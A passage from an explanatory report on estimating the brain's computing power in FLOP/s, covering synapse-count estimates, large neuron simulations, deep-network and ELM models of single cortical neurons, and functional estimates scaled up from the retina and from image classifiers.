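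Carlsmith's expectation would be wrong if slow signals depended on fast, local events that a coarse model could not summarise. There are some reasons to think they might. One form of learning depends on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes, even though the chemical changes that follow can last much longer. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that the usual division between fast and slow processes partly reflects the limits of experiments and computers, and that in real nervous systems the two interact. If a model had to update every slow variable as often as the fastest one, it could need several orders of magnitude more computing power.

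### Older estimates by the unit they count

Most older estimates also multiply a number of parts by a rate, so much of the difference between them comes from what they count. Merkle and Freitas, the two workshop participants, counted events at synapses, as did the inventor Ray Kurzweil and, in an earlier paper, Bostrom. The philosopher Paul Thagard suggested treating the brain's proteins as processors, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated the computing power needed to simulate its molecules. Carlsmith collected the figures below.

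| Unit counted | Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events | Freitas (1996) | 10^13 synapses × 10 per second, in 64-bit words | about 10^12 |
| Synaptic events | Merkle (1989) | 10^15 synapses × 10 per second | 10^16 |
| Synaptic events | Kurzweil (1999) | 10^14 synapses × 200 per second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Synaptic events | Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10^14 synapses × 100 per second × 5 bits | about 10^17 |
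| Synaptic events, with processing in dendrites | Kurzweil (2005) | 10^16 events per second × 1,000 operations | 10^19 |
| Proteins | Thagard (2002) | each protein as a processor | 10^21 |
| Molecules | Markram (2018) | molecular simulation in real time | 4 × 10^29 |

The first four estimates differ by five orders of magnitude even though they all count synaptic events. Freitas assumed few synapses and treated 64 separate one-bit signals as one operation. Kurzweil and Bostrom assumed that synapses receive 100 or 200 spikes per second, at least a hundred times the rates that the brain's energy supply seems to allow. Merkle and Kurzweil nearly agree because Merkle's higher number of synapses offsets Kurzweil's higher spike rate. Carlsmith points out that if counting synaptic events is the wrong approach, none of these estimates is a good guide, however closely they agree.

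Reports of estimates at finer levels are less consistent. Carlsmith reports Thagard's figure as 10^21, but Sandberg and Bostrom report it as 10^23. The passage that Carlsmith quotes also gives a billion proteins times 100 billion neurons as 10^17, when the product is 10^20. Jack Tuszynski's estimate counts changes in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give a cell its shape. Carlsmith reports it as 10^21, but Sandberg and Bostrom report it as 10^28.

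Two estimates for simulating the brain's molecules can be based on very different models. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^43 operations per second is more than 13 orders of magnitude above Markram's 4 × 10^29. Spread over 10^25 molecules, Markram's figure is only 40,000 operations per molecule per second, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom's model updates each molecule 10^15 times per second. Markram must therefore have assumed far longer time steps or far fewer parts.

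### Large simulations so far

Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, if speed doesn't matter. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 simple neurons with 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the run took 4.2 million times as long as the activity it simulated, or about 49 days for one second. Running it in real time would have required about 3 × 10^17 processor cycles per second.

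More detailed neurons slow a simulation down. A 2007 simulation of 8 million simple neurons on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer ran ten times slower than real time. A 2006 simulation on another Blue Gene, with six compartments per neuron, ran about 6,000 times slower than real time. It had nearly three times as many neurons but only about a fifth as many synapses. The programs and hardware also differed, so the extra compartments may not explain the whole difference in speed.

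Recent simulations reach human scale and run much faster than earlier ones. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes (separate computers linked by a fast network) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which would equal the computing power needed for real time only if the simulation kept pace with a living brain. Feng and colleagues also describe another group's model, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, that ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Both models have fewer synapses than the neocortex alone, which has 164 trillion by the most precise count.

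CerebroSim's neurons are *leaky integrate-and-fire* models. Each adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The number of neurons in each small region and the strength of the connections between regions came from brain scans, but the program drew the strength and delay of each individual connection at random. The connections do not change with experience, because Feng and colleagues judged there was too little evidence to set learning rules for a whole brain. As an example of the results, they plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four small regions of the cortex. Activity was steady in a simulated normal brain and more irregular and clustered in a simulated epileptic one, but this does not show that the model can see, remember or speak.

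The largest simulation of a mouse cortex has fewer but more detailed neurons. Feng and colleagues report that it ran 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for electrophysiological detail works out at 10^7 FLOP/s per synapse, so this model would need 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s to run in real time. If that is about right, Fugaku would take more than half a minute to simulate one second at that speed. The node and operation counts measure the program's performance but don't show whether the simulated cortex behaves like a mouse's.

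Fly brains are small enough for researchers to base a model on the wiring of real neurons. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018) describes an early model called Flysim, which contained more than 20,000 of the fruit fly's roughly 135,000 neurons, also as leaky integrate-and-fire models. Its builders estimated where the synapses were from how close the neurons lay to one another. The model's firing was more varied and less prone to runaway activity than that of a version with randomly shuffled connections. The wiring evidently matters, but this test did not require the model to do anything that a fly does.

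Researchers have since mapped the wiring of whole adult fly brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the whole brain now reproduce known activity in some circuits, and that one graphics processor can simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a simulation of the fly's wiring on Loihi 2, a chip designed to process spikes. Models of the worm *C. elegans* with simulated bodies have progressed since Carlsmith's report and now reproduce specific behaviours, but not the worm's full range.

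No simulation of this kind has yet shown which level of abstraction is enough. Most models leave out neuropeptides and similar chemicals, and no method can record the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. If a fly model failed, the reason would therefore be as hard to identify as it was for the earlier worm models. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, so that modellers can learn which details matter before they try to simulate a mammal's brain.

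### Memory and communication

CerebroSim used only about 1 per cent of its nodes' peak arithmetic speed, mainly because a spiking network needs little arithmetic for the amount of data it holds. A node of LineShine has 576 gigabytes of memory and can perform up to 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network needs 8,000 terabytes of memory, which would fill about 14,000 nodes. If 10^15 spikes arrive at its synapses every second, nine nodes could do the arithmetic at one operation per spike, and about 830 could do it at 100 operations per spike.

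At finer levels, processing becomes a tighter limit than memory. An electrophysiological model needs only slightly more memory than a spiking network, but its 10^22 FLOP/s would require more than 80 million nodes. This difference between levels may explain why Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing to be a more serious obstacle than storage, while Zanichelli and colleagues, writing after human-scale simulations of simple neurons, ranked memory and the links between chips as the main obstacles.

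Sending spikes between nodes is another bottleneck. A spike carries very little information, but it may have to reach neurons on thousands of nodes. CerebroSim's messages average 357 bytes, while network links work efficiently only with messages of several thousand bytes, so the program bundles messages that are going the same way. It also makes use of the time signals take to travel through a real brain. If a spike is due to arrive 75 steps later, the program can send it while the processors work on the steps in between. Together these methods made the whole program 59 to 262 per cent faster than a version that used standard communication software. But when Feng and colleagues spread a model of half a brain over all 18,432 nodes, each node had too little arithmetic to fill the time that communication took, and efficiency fell to 71 per cent.

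The program saved memory by not storing the synapses. Each neuron has a number from which the program can regenerate the same random connections whenever the neuron fires, much as Izhikevich's simulation regenerated its anatomy. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 22 per cent of the original. But regeneration works only because the connections are random and never change. Synaptic weights that a person has learned can't be regenerated this way, so a model that keeps someone's memories, or forms new ones, has to store its weights.

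## How much computation it takes to stand in for one neuron

A neuron turns the spikes it receives into spikes of its own, and a program can imitate that step with little computation or an enormous amount. Carlsmith compared five models for a brain of 10^11 neurons, from the unit that most artificial neural networks use to a detailed reconstruction of a cell. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) describes one of the five, a deep (many-layered) artificial network trained to imitate a cortical neuron.

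| Model | What it represents | What it omits | FLOPs per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit | An average spike rate | Single spikes, memory of earlier input | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model | Voltage and one slower variable | Separate ion channels, dendrites | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | Voltage and the channels that produce a spike | Dendrites | 1,200 | 10^17 |
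| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | Spikes and voltage in response to input at each synapse | The parts of the cell | 10^7 | 10^21 |
| Detailed compartmental model | Voltage and channels in every section of the cell | Most of the chemistry, learning | 10^10 | 10^24 |

A threshold unit passes on its total input, or outputs zero if the total is negative. Izhikevich's model produces single spikes from two equations:

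**v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I**

**u′ = a(bv − u)**

Here v is the membrane voltage in millivolts, I is the input current and u is a slower variable that pulls the voltage back down. When v reaches 30, the program records a spike, resets v and raises u. A modeller can reproduce the firing patterns of many types of cell by adjusting a, b and the two numbers that control the reset. The simplest integrate-and-fire models take about 5 FLOPs per millisecond, compared with this model's 13. But unlike the most common excitatory cells in the cortex, they cannot gradually slow their firing under a steady input.

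The 1952 Hodgkin-Huxley model simulates the opening and closing of the ion channels that produce each spike, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. It treats the cell as a single point with one voltage, whereas a compartmental model divides the cell into compartments and solves such equations for each one.

The models in the table do not all cover the same computation. The first three start from an input that has already been summed, so the computation they need must be added to the estimate for synapses. The last two receive spikes at separate synapses and also cover processing in the dendrites.

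Carlsmith marks 10^24 with a question mark. He multiplied the computation needed for the deep network by about a thousand, because Beniaguev and colleagues reported that their network ran some 2,000 times as fast as the compartmental model. Part of that speedup came from running the network on graphics processors, so the difference in the amount of arithmetic may be smaller. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a similar level of detail was 10^22, a hundred times lower.

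### A deep network trained to imitate one cell

The deep network is the main evidence that replacing a single neuron might take a great deal of computation. Beniaguev and colleagues trained it to imitate a compartmental model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron from the rat's cortex with a long dendrite that reaches towards the brain's surface. They used a model because nobody can control or record all of a living neuron's synapses at once. They sent random spikes to the model's synapses, recorded its voltage and spikes every millisecond, and trained artificial networks to predict both from the input alone.

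A network with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded. It used the previous 153 milliseconds of input and accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variance in the cell's voltage. To predict spikes, it scored every millisecond. The researchers measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a random millisecond with a spike scores higher than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The network reached 0.9911, which is less exact than it sounds because silent milliseconds are so common. If a cell spikes once in a second, on average about nine of the 999 silent milliseconds will score higher than the one with the spike, though some of the nine may be right beside it.

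Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, a type of channel. An ordinary excitatory channel opens when a chemical signal arrives, but an NMDA receptor passes much current only if the voltage around it is already raised. The effect of one spike therefore depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed these receptors from the compartmental model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and 43 milliseconds of history reached an AUC of 0.9913.

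The study appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2021, and Beniaguev (2023) reprinted it in a doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*. The thesis version compares 137 networks. When the modelled neuron had NMDA receptors, only networks with five to eight layers reached an AUC of 0.9910. The seven-layer network also worked on inputs unlike any in its training, such as bursts of synchronised spikes on one part of the cell.

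Carlsmith calculated the network's cost from the size of its layers. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds in 128 channels, and each of the other six combines 128 channels in the same way:

**1,278 × 35 × 128 + 6 × (128 × 35 × 128) ≈ 9.2 million**

Each of these 9.2 million weights is used in one multiplication and one addition per simulated millisecond. Rounding up gives 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

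More than half of that arithmetic goes into reading the raw input. The same is true of the network that was sufficient when the neuron had no NMDA receptors. That network had one hidden layer instead of seven, but if it took the same 1,278 inputs, it had 1,278 × 43 × 128 weights, or about 7 million. It would have saved less than a quarter of the multiplications.

Beniaguev and colleagues also tried their method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, whose computing requirements are known. A network with one hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly by reading 100 inputs over 80 milliseconds. That takes 8,000 weights, or 16,000 FLOPs per millisecond. Simulating the neuron directly takes about 5 FLOPs per millisecond, plus at most 200 to weight and add its inputs. The method found the right structure but overstated the computation needed by about 80 times.

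### Smaller models of the same cell

Beniaguev and his co-authors described the size of their network as an upper bound. They suspected the bound was fairly tight, because their method had produced a simple network for a simple neuron. They published their data so that others could look for a smaller network.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found models that were much smaller. The earlier network keeps no record of the cell's present condition, so at every step it has to work that condition out again from past input. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron carries the condition forward in about 20 numbers, called memory units. At each step, a small network reads the latest input and the current memory, then proposes a change, Δm, to each unit m:

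**m(t) = κ m(t − 1) + λ(1 − κ) Δm(t), where κ = e^(−1/τ)**

The time scale τ, in milliseconds, sets how quickly a unit's value decays, and λ sets how far the value can move in one step. If τ is 25, κ is about 0.96, and 37 per cent of the old value remains after 25 milliseconds.

A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up the weighted inputs on each of 45 stretches of dendrite and feeds only these 45 sums into the small network. Accuracy fell when the researchers ignored which synapses were neighbours, so the grouping evidently reflects something about the cell.

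The table shows the whole-brain figure recalculated for each model, assuming one multiplication and one addition per parameter per simulated millisecond. The ELM models need extra operations, but too few to change the order of magnitude.

| Model fitted to the same simulated cell | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.9911 | 2 × 10^21 |
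| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 1 × 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | over 0.991 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| Smallest successful Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.9117 | 2.6 × 10^17 |

The estimate fell by a factor of nearly 2,000 without any change in the cell or loss of accuracy. It can fall further because 4,500 of the parameters in the 8,104-parameter model are synaptic weights, which a program uses only when a spike arrives. The other parameters take about 7,000 FLOPs per millisecond for one neuron, or 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

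Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large cortical cell. Most of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, with only a few short dendrites. If the 8,104-parameter model were needed only for the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex, simulating them would take about 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's range.

Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which the largest brain simulations use, did much worse on this test. Their AUC was 0.9117, which means that about 88 of every 1,000 silent milliseconds would score higher than a millisecond with a spike, compared with eight or nine for the successful models. But closing that gap took only about four times as many parameters.

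The size of a fitted model is therefore an upper bound on the computation needed to imitate one target to one standard of accuracy, not a measurement of the cell. A better design can lower the bound, as the ELM neuron did, and a stricter standard or a harder target could raise it. The target here was a simulated rat neuron that did not learn and had 1,278 inputs, while a human neuron may have up to 10,000 synapses. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that it is not obvious that such compartmental models capture everything a neuron does.

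Needing a large fitted model to predict a neuron's output also doesn't mean that the neuron can perform equally large computations. A hurricane can't do the work of a supercomputer, even though predicting it may take one. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this directly by teaching a living pyramidal neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

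### Dendrites as trees

Dario Amodei, another adviser, gave a general reason to expect that modeling dendrites takes little computation. Much of what they do seems to be adding up the inputs on one branch and applying a *nonlinearity*, an operation whose output is not proportional to its input. Dendrites branch like a tree, and a tree cannot have more branching points than tips, so the number of nonlinearities cannot exceed the number of inputs.

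Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing 1 FLOP for an addition and 10 for a nonlinearity. Without dendrites, the neuron adds all its inputs and applies one nonlinearity:

**1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs**

With ten branches of 100 inputs each, every branch applies its own nonlinearity, and the cell body then adds the ten results and applies a last one:

**10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs**

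The branches make the neuron more versatile but add only 11 per cent to the computation it needs. Even with a separate branch for every input, the total would be 12,010 FLOPs, an increase of about 11 times the original amount.

That limit holds only if the program already processes every input at every time step. Suppose instead that it processes synapses only when spikes arrive, and that each of the 1,000 inputs carries one spike per second, so that one spike arrives per millisecond on average. Simulating the neuron without dendrites then takes 1 + 10, or 11 FLOPs per millisecond. Simulating a neuron with 100 branches that each recalculate their nonlinearity every millisecond takes 1 + 100 × 10 + 100 + 10, or 1,111. Dendrites therefore multiply the computation by about 100, and Carlsmith accepts that they could add two or three orders of magnitude to an estimate based on counting spikes.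 A program might avoid some of this increase by updating branches less often.

Experiments on simulated cells partly support Amodei's picture. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues modelled a pyramidal neuron as a two-layer network, with one unit for each branch. The network explained 94 per cent of the variance in a detailed model's responses, compared with 82 per cent for a single-layer network. Branch-ELM's success suggests that simple addition describes well what happens within a short stretch of dendrite.

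Other results show that adding inputs and applying one nonlinearity is too simple a model. Beniaguev and colleagues studied a single branch with nine synapses, where the cell's response depends on the order in which the synapses fire. Imitating the branch took four hidden units, one of which responded most to activity that moved from the tip towards the cell body. Spikes can also travel backwards from the cell body into the dendrites, so branches can affect one another. In Branch-ELM, the small network that receives the 45 sums can combine any of them with any other, which would be impossible in a strict tree. But this network has only about 3,500 parameters. Branches therefore interact more than they would in a strict tree, but modelling the interactions in this cell took fairly little computation.

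### Few bits in and out

Carlsmith argued that only a cell's signals matter. Some of the experts he consulted went further and argued that these signals carry so little information that the process that turns input into output must be simple.

A neuron receives and sends little information. Suppose it has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each synapse receives one spike per second, and the time of a spike matters to the nearest millisecond. Specifying one of 1,000 milliseconds takes about 10 bits, so the neuron receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. If it also sends one spike per second, it sends about 10 bits per second.

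However, processing a small number of bits can still require a lot of computation. Carlsmith's example is RSA-240, a 240-digit number that mathematicians set as a factoring challenge. Written in binary, it takes about 800 bits, which a neuron could receive in less than a tenth of a second. Its two prime factors together are no longer than the number itself, but finding them took the equivalent of 900 years on one 2.1-gigahertz processor core, or about 6 × 10^19 clock cycles.

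The count of bits alone does not rule out that neurons factor large numbers, which nobody thinks they do, so the argument needs a further premise about what kinds of computation a cell can carry out. Carlsmith suspected that a good version of the argument exists but had not seen one. The argument about signals shows which parts of a cell can be left out of a model, but not how much computing the remaining parts need.

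The success of artificial neural networks is a different kind of evidence that replicating a neuron takes little computation. Their units are extremely simple, and designers can usually replace one nonlinearity with another without much harm, so the details of firing may matter little. But the usefulness of simple units doesn't show that one of them can replace one biological neuron.

In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) tested whether simple units are the best use of limited resources. They built networks of ELM neurons and divided a fixed number of parameters between having more neurons and having more complex ones. In one task, the networks had to add two spoken digits, received as spikes, and in the other they had to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. Networks of very simple neurons did badly on both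 tasks, as did networks of a few very complex ones.

On the text task, the best network at one parameter budget had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each, and the best at four times that budget had 1,024 neurons with 25 memory units each. Neurons of intermediate complexity also did best when the researchers fixed the number of FLOPs instead of parameters. The best neurons had roughly as many memory units as the ELM model needed to imitate the pyramidal cell. Two tasks are too few to show that this is more than a coincidence, but the result counts against assuming that the complexity of real neurons is waste.

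### How accurate a neuron model has to be

All these estimates depend on which errors a modeller is willing to accept. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the exact times of spikes matter or only their average rate. Timing clearly matters for some senses, such as hearing. Barn owls locate sounds with neurons whose spikes are precise to a fraction of a millisecond. In many other experiments, researchers count spikes over longer periods, and some devices that read signals from the brain work well with counts over 20 to 100 milliseconds. A model that updates every 50 milliseconds takes one-fiftieth as many steps as one that updates every millisecond. But some simulated networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise correctly only with steps of 0.001 milliseconds, which would require a thousand times as many steps as updating every millisecond.

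Experimenters can apply Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, that errors should stay within the brain's own noise, to a single neuron by repeating a stimulus and measuring how much the response varies. *System Identification of a Multi-timescale Adaptive Threshold Neuronal Model* (2018) describes a benchmark in which experimenters injected four different currents into rat cortical neurons, four times each, and scaled every model's score by how reliably the neuron repeated its spikes. In 2014 Richard Naud and colleagues published a two-compartment model that matched 50 per cent of a pyramidal cell's spikes. The cell's own repeats matched one another only about 69 per cent of the time, so the model's scaled score was 72 per cent.

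Some models with no biological detail do well by this standard. In *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025) trained artificial networks on recordings of speech and used their layers to predict spikes in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys. They counted spikes in periods of 50 milliseconds or less. At some recording sites, the networks explained nearly all of the variance that repeated from trial to trial.

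But variation between trials is not always noise, because a neuron may respond differently to the same sound when the animal's attention or hunger changes. A model that leaves out this effect would pass the test and still lack something the brain uses. A model can also score well on average and still make a rare but serious error. Carlsmith reports an example from the neuroscientist Stephen Baccus, in which a model of vision misses only the tiger hiding in the bushes.

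The best check is whether the whole circuit still does its job. Researchers can apply this check to a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces a few steady rhythms to drive the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Single-compartment models of the Hodgkin-Huxley type reproduce these rhythms. In 2004 Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit, varying the synapse strengths and cell properties, and many very different versions produced almost the same rhythm. A replica of this circuit would therefore not need any particular animal's values, and a simple program that switched the muscles on and off in order might be enough.

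Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, pointed out to Carlsmith that such a program would lack the real circuit's ability to move smoothly between modes of operation. The circuit's varied ion channels help it make these transitions, which most models cannot make. Two models can match the circuit equally well at one rhythm but differ once conditions change, so a modeller has to know the range of conditions the model must cover before deciding which details to drop.

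### Simple neurons in the worm and the fly

The nervous systems of worms and flies allow a similar check on a larger scale, because researchers know their wiring and can activate chosen neurons. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the head of the worm *C. elegans* one at a time and recorded the responses of the others, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. A model derived from the wiring predicted these responses poorly. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the discrepancy came from chemical signals that travel outside synapses. A model with more complex neurons would still miss these signals if it connected the neurons only through the known synapses.

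Simple models have done better in the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's central brain with more than 125,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They took the connections from the wiring map and used each neuron's predicted chemical messenger to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and the researchers confirmed this in living flies. When they activated touch-sensitive neurons instead, the activity spread to the circuit that flies use to clean their antennae.

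Simulating the neurons in this model takes a total of about 10^9 FLOP/s, at 5 to 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond. If each neuron needed the seven-layer network, the total would be 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

A model of the fly's visual system gave a similar result. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of neuron in the circuits that detect motion, using a single voltage for each cell. They fixed the connections according to the wiring map and trained the unknown properties of the cells and synapses until the network could detect motion. Its neurons' activity then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, which the researchers had not used in training.

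The successes cover feeding, grooming and motion detection, where signals pass fairly directly from the senses towards a known response. Neurons in Shiu's model stay silent until something excites them, so the model cannot show the effect of inhibiting a normally active neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues note that many different sets of parameters often fit recordings of an undisturbed brain, as in the crab's stomach circuit. They recommend judging a model by how it responds when an experimenter disturbs particular neurons and how it behaves in a simulated body.

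A hungry fly and a well-fed one can have the same wiring and still respond differently to sugar, but a model with fixed connections and no neuropeptides or similar chemicals gives the same response for both.

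## Estimates from what the brain does and from physical limits

A *mechanistic* estimate counts neurons or synapses and adds up the computing power needed to model each one, so it depends on knowing which parts of the brain matter. Two other methods seem not to require this knowledge. A *functional* estimate takes the computing power of an artificial system that already does part of the brain's work and scales it up to the whole brain. A *limit* estimate uses the brain's energy supply to calculate how much computation the laws of physics allow.

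All three methods produce a figure in FLOP/s, which people often call the computing power "equivalent" to the brain. Carlsmith distinguishes four things they could mean by this:

- the computing power it takes to perform the brain's tasks by any method at all
- the computing power it takes to perform them in a brain-like way, with some stated resemblance between the machine's inner workings and the brain's
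- the computing power of a system that does the tasks and that people could actually find, through a realistic process of training or engineering
- a rating by analogy with manufactured computers, such as the 10^14 FLOP/s of a V100 chip

The first meaning has the same problem as the steel bridge, because studying the brain cannot reveal the minimum computing power needed to do its tasks. Asking how many bricks the steel bridge is *equivalent* to is worse, because it has no answer until someone specifies what the bricks have to do.

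Requiring a brain-like method does not determine how much computing power is needed either. A program might divide work between two hemispheres as the brain does, but use the most efficient method available within each. It would be brain-like in one respect, but we would learn almost nothing about neurons from its computing power. Carlsmith finds the same problem with the 6502 processor. Nobody can work out how many FLOP/s it takes to play *Donkey Kong* "the way the 6502 does it" without first choosing whether to describe the processor in terms of transistors, gates or larger units. A sound method should also reproduce the V100's rating of 10^14 FLOP/s, but counting its transistors gives hundreds of thousands of times that. Measuring a brain cannot determine which systems people could find, because that depends on future research.

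Carlsmith therefore looks only for an amount of computing power that is sufficient, not the minimum. Paul Christiano, the Open Philanthropy adviser, expected the two to be close for at least some tasks, which the brain performs almost as efficiently as possible and with most of its resources, but nobody has tested this.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina, the sheet of neurons at the back of the eye, is one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system. Its output leaves through about a million *ganglion cells*, whose axons form the optic nerve. In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec treated the retina as a device that detects edges and motion in a million small patches of the image. In his experience with robot vision, a program needed about 100 calculations for each detection. He allowed ten detections per second, because people cannot tell separate frames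 apart when they come faster than that:

**10^6 patches × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations = 10^9 calculations per second**

The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and arrived at 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina compensates for the delay in its own signals when an object moves, responds when an expected flash in a regular series doesn't appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day. More recent models are instead built to predict the spikes of the retina's ganglion cells. Carlsmith calculated the computing power required by two such networks.

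Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the responses of salamander ganglion cells to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses, compared with the cells' own reliability of 0.8 across repeated showings. The network performs about 2 × 10^10 FLOPs to predict one second of one cell's output. Most of those operations process the image, and their results can be shared by many cells, so predicting one second of output from 2,500 cells would take only 2.24 × 10^10 FLOPs. That is about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 FLOP/s for a million cells. Eleanor Batty and colleagues used a two-layer network on primate cells and captured about 80 per cent of the variance that a model could explain. If each cell needs its own copy, this network would take about 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina.

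The table scales all three retina figures up to the brain in several ways.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Moravec (10^9) | Maheswaranathan (10^13) | Batty (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3–10^4 | 10^12–10^13 | 10^16–10^17 | 10^17–10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3–10^5 | 4 × 10^12–10^14 | 4 × 10^16–10^18 | 4 × 10^17–10^19 |
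| Synapses | 10^5–10^6 | 10^14–10^15 | 10^18–10^19 | 10^19–10^20 |

The results span eight orders of magnitude, three of which come from the choice of scaling factor. Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the brain emulation roadmap, objected that the tissues are too different and preferred to count neurons.

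The other five orders of magnitude arise within the retina, and much of that gap probably reflects a difference in what the computation has to produce. A robot avoiding walls needs the edges in an image, and any program that finds them will do. An implant for a blind person has to send signals down the optic nerve that the rest of the brain can use, so its output must be much closer to the natural spikes. Because "what the retina does" can mean either, a functional estimate has to specify a level of description, just as a mechanistic one does.

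Some of the gap may also arise because the network uses more computation than the task needs. The salamander network uses 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s on a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. An efficient image classifier running ten times per second uses about 10^10 FLOP/s, takes 60 times as many input values and identifies objects, which a retina cannot do. The estimate also depends on how much of the network the cells share. Experiments usually cover 5 to 15 cells, and dividing the network's computation among ten cells instead of 2,500 would raise the figure for the retina from 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

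On the other hand, researchers trained both networks on a narrow range of scenes, and neither network adapts to changes in brightness. The retina also changes less with experience than the rest of the brain and has fewer feedback loops, so estimates scaled up from it may leave out much of the computation needed for learning. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as weak evidence that the brain might need more than the 10^17 FLOP/s at the top of his mechanistic range.

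### Recognising objects

Image classifiers offer a second starting point, because their layers predict activity in the visual cortex fairly well. One efficient classifier, EfficientNet-B2, sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Its top five labels include the correct one about 95 per cent of the time, roughly matching human accuracy. It uses 10^9 FLOPs per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

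Getting from there to a whole brain requires two more numbers:

**brain FLOP/s = 10^10 × (extra computation to match human vision) ÷ (share of the brain that does this job)**

Carlsmith had to guess both. The table shows his three combinations.

| Share of visual cortex that classifies images | Share of the whole brain | Extra computation | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1–1% | 10 times | 10^13–10^14 |
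| 1% | 0.01–0.1% | 100 times | 10^15–10^16 |
| 0.3% | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

The extra computation accounts for ways people still saw better than the classifier. Ten times as much would roughly cover the difference between the classifier's 150,000 input values and the optic nerve's million fibres. A network that is better at recognising objects photographed in unusual positions uses about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. To get 1,000, Carlsmith multiplied by another ten, which he admits he more or less made up.

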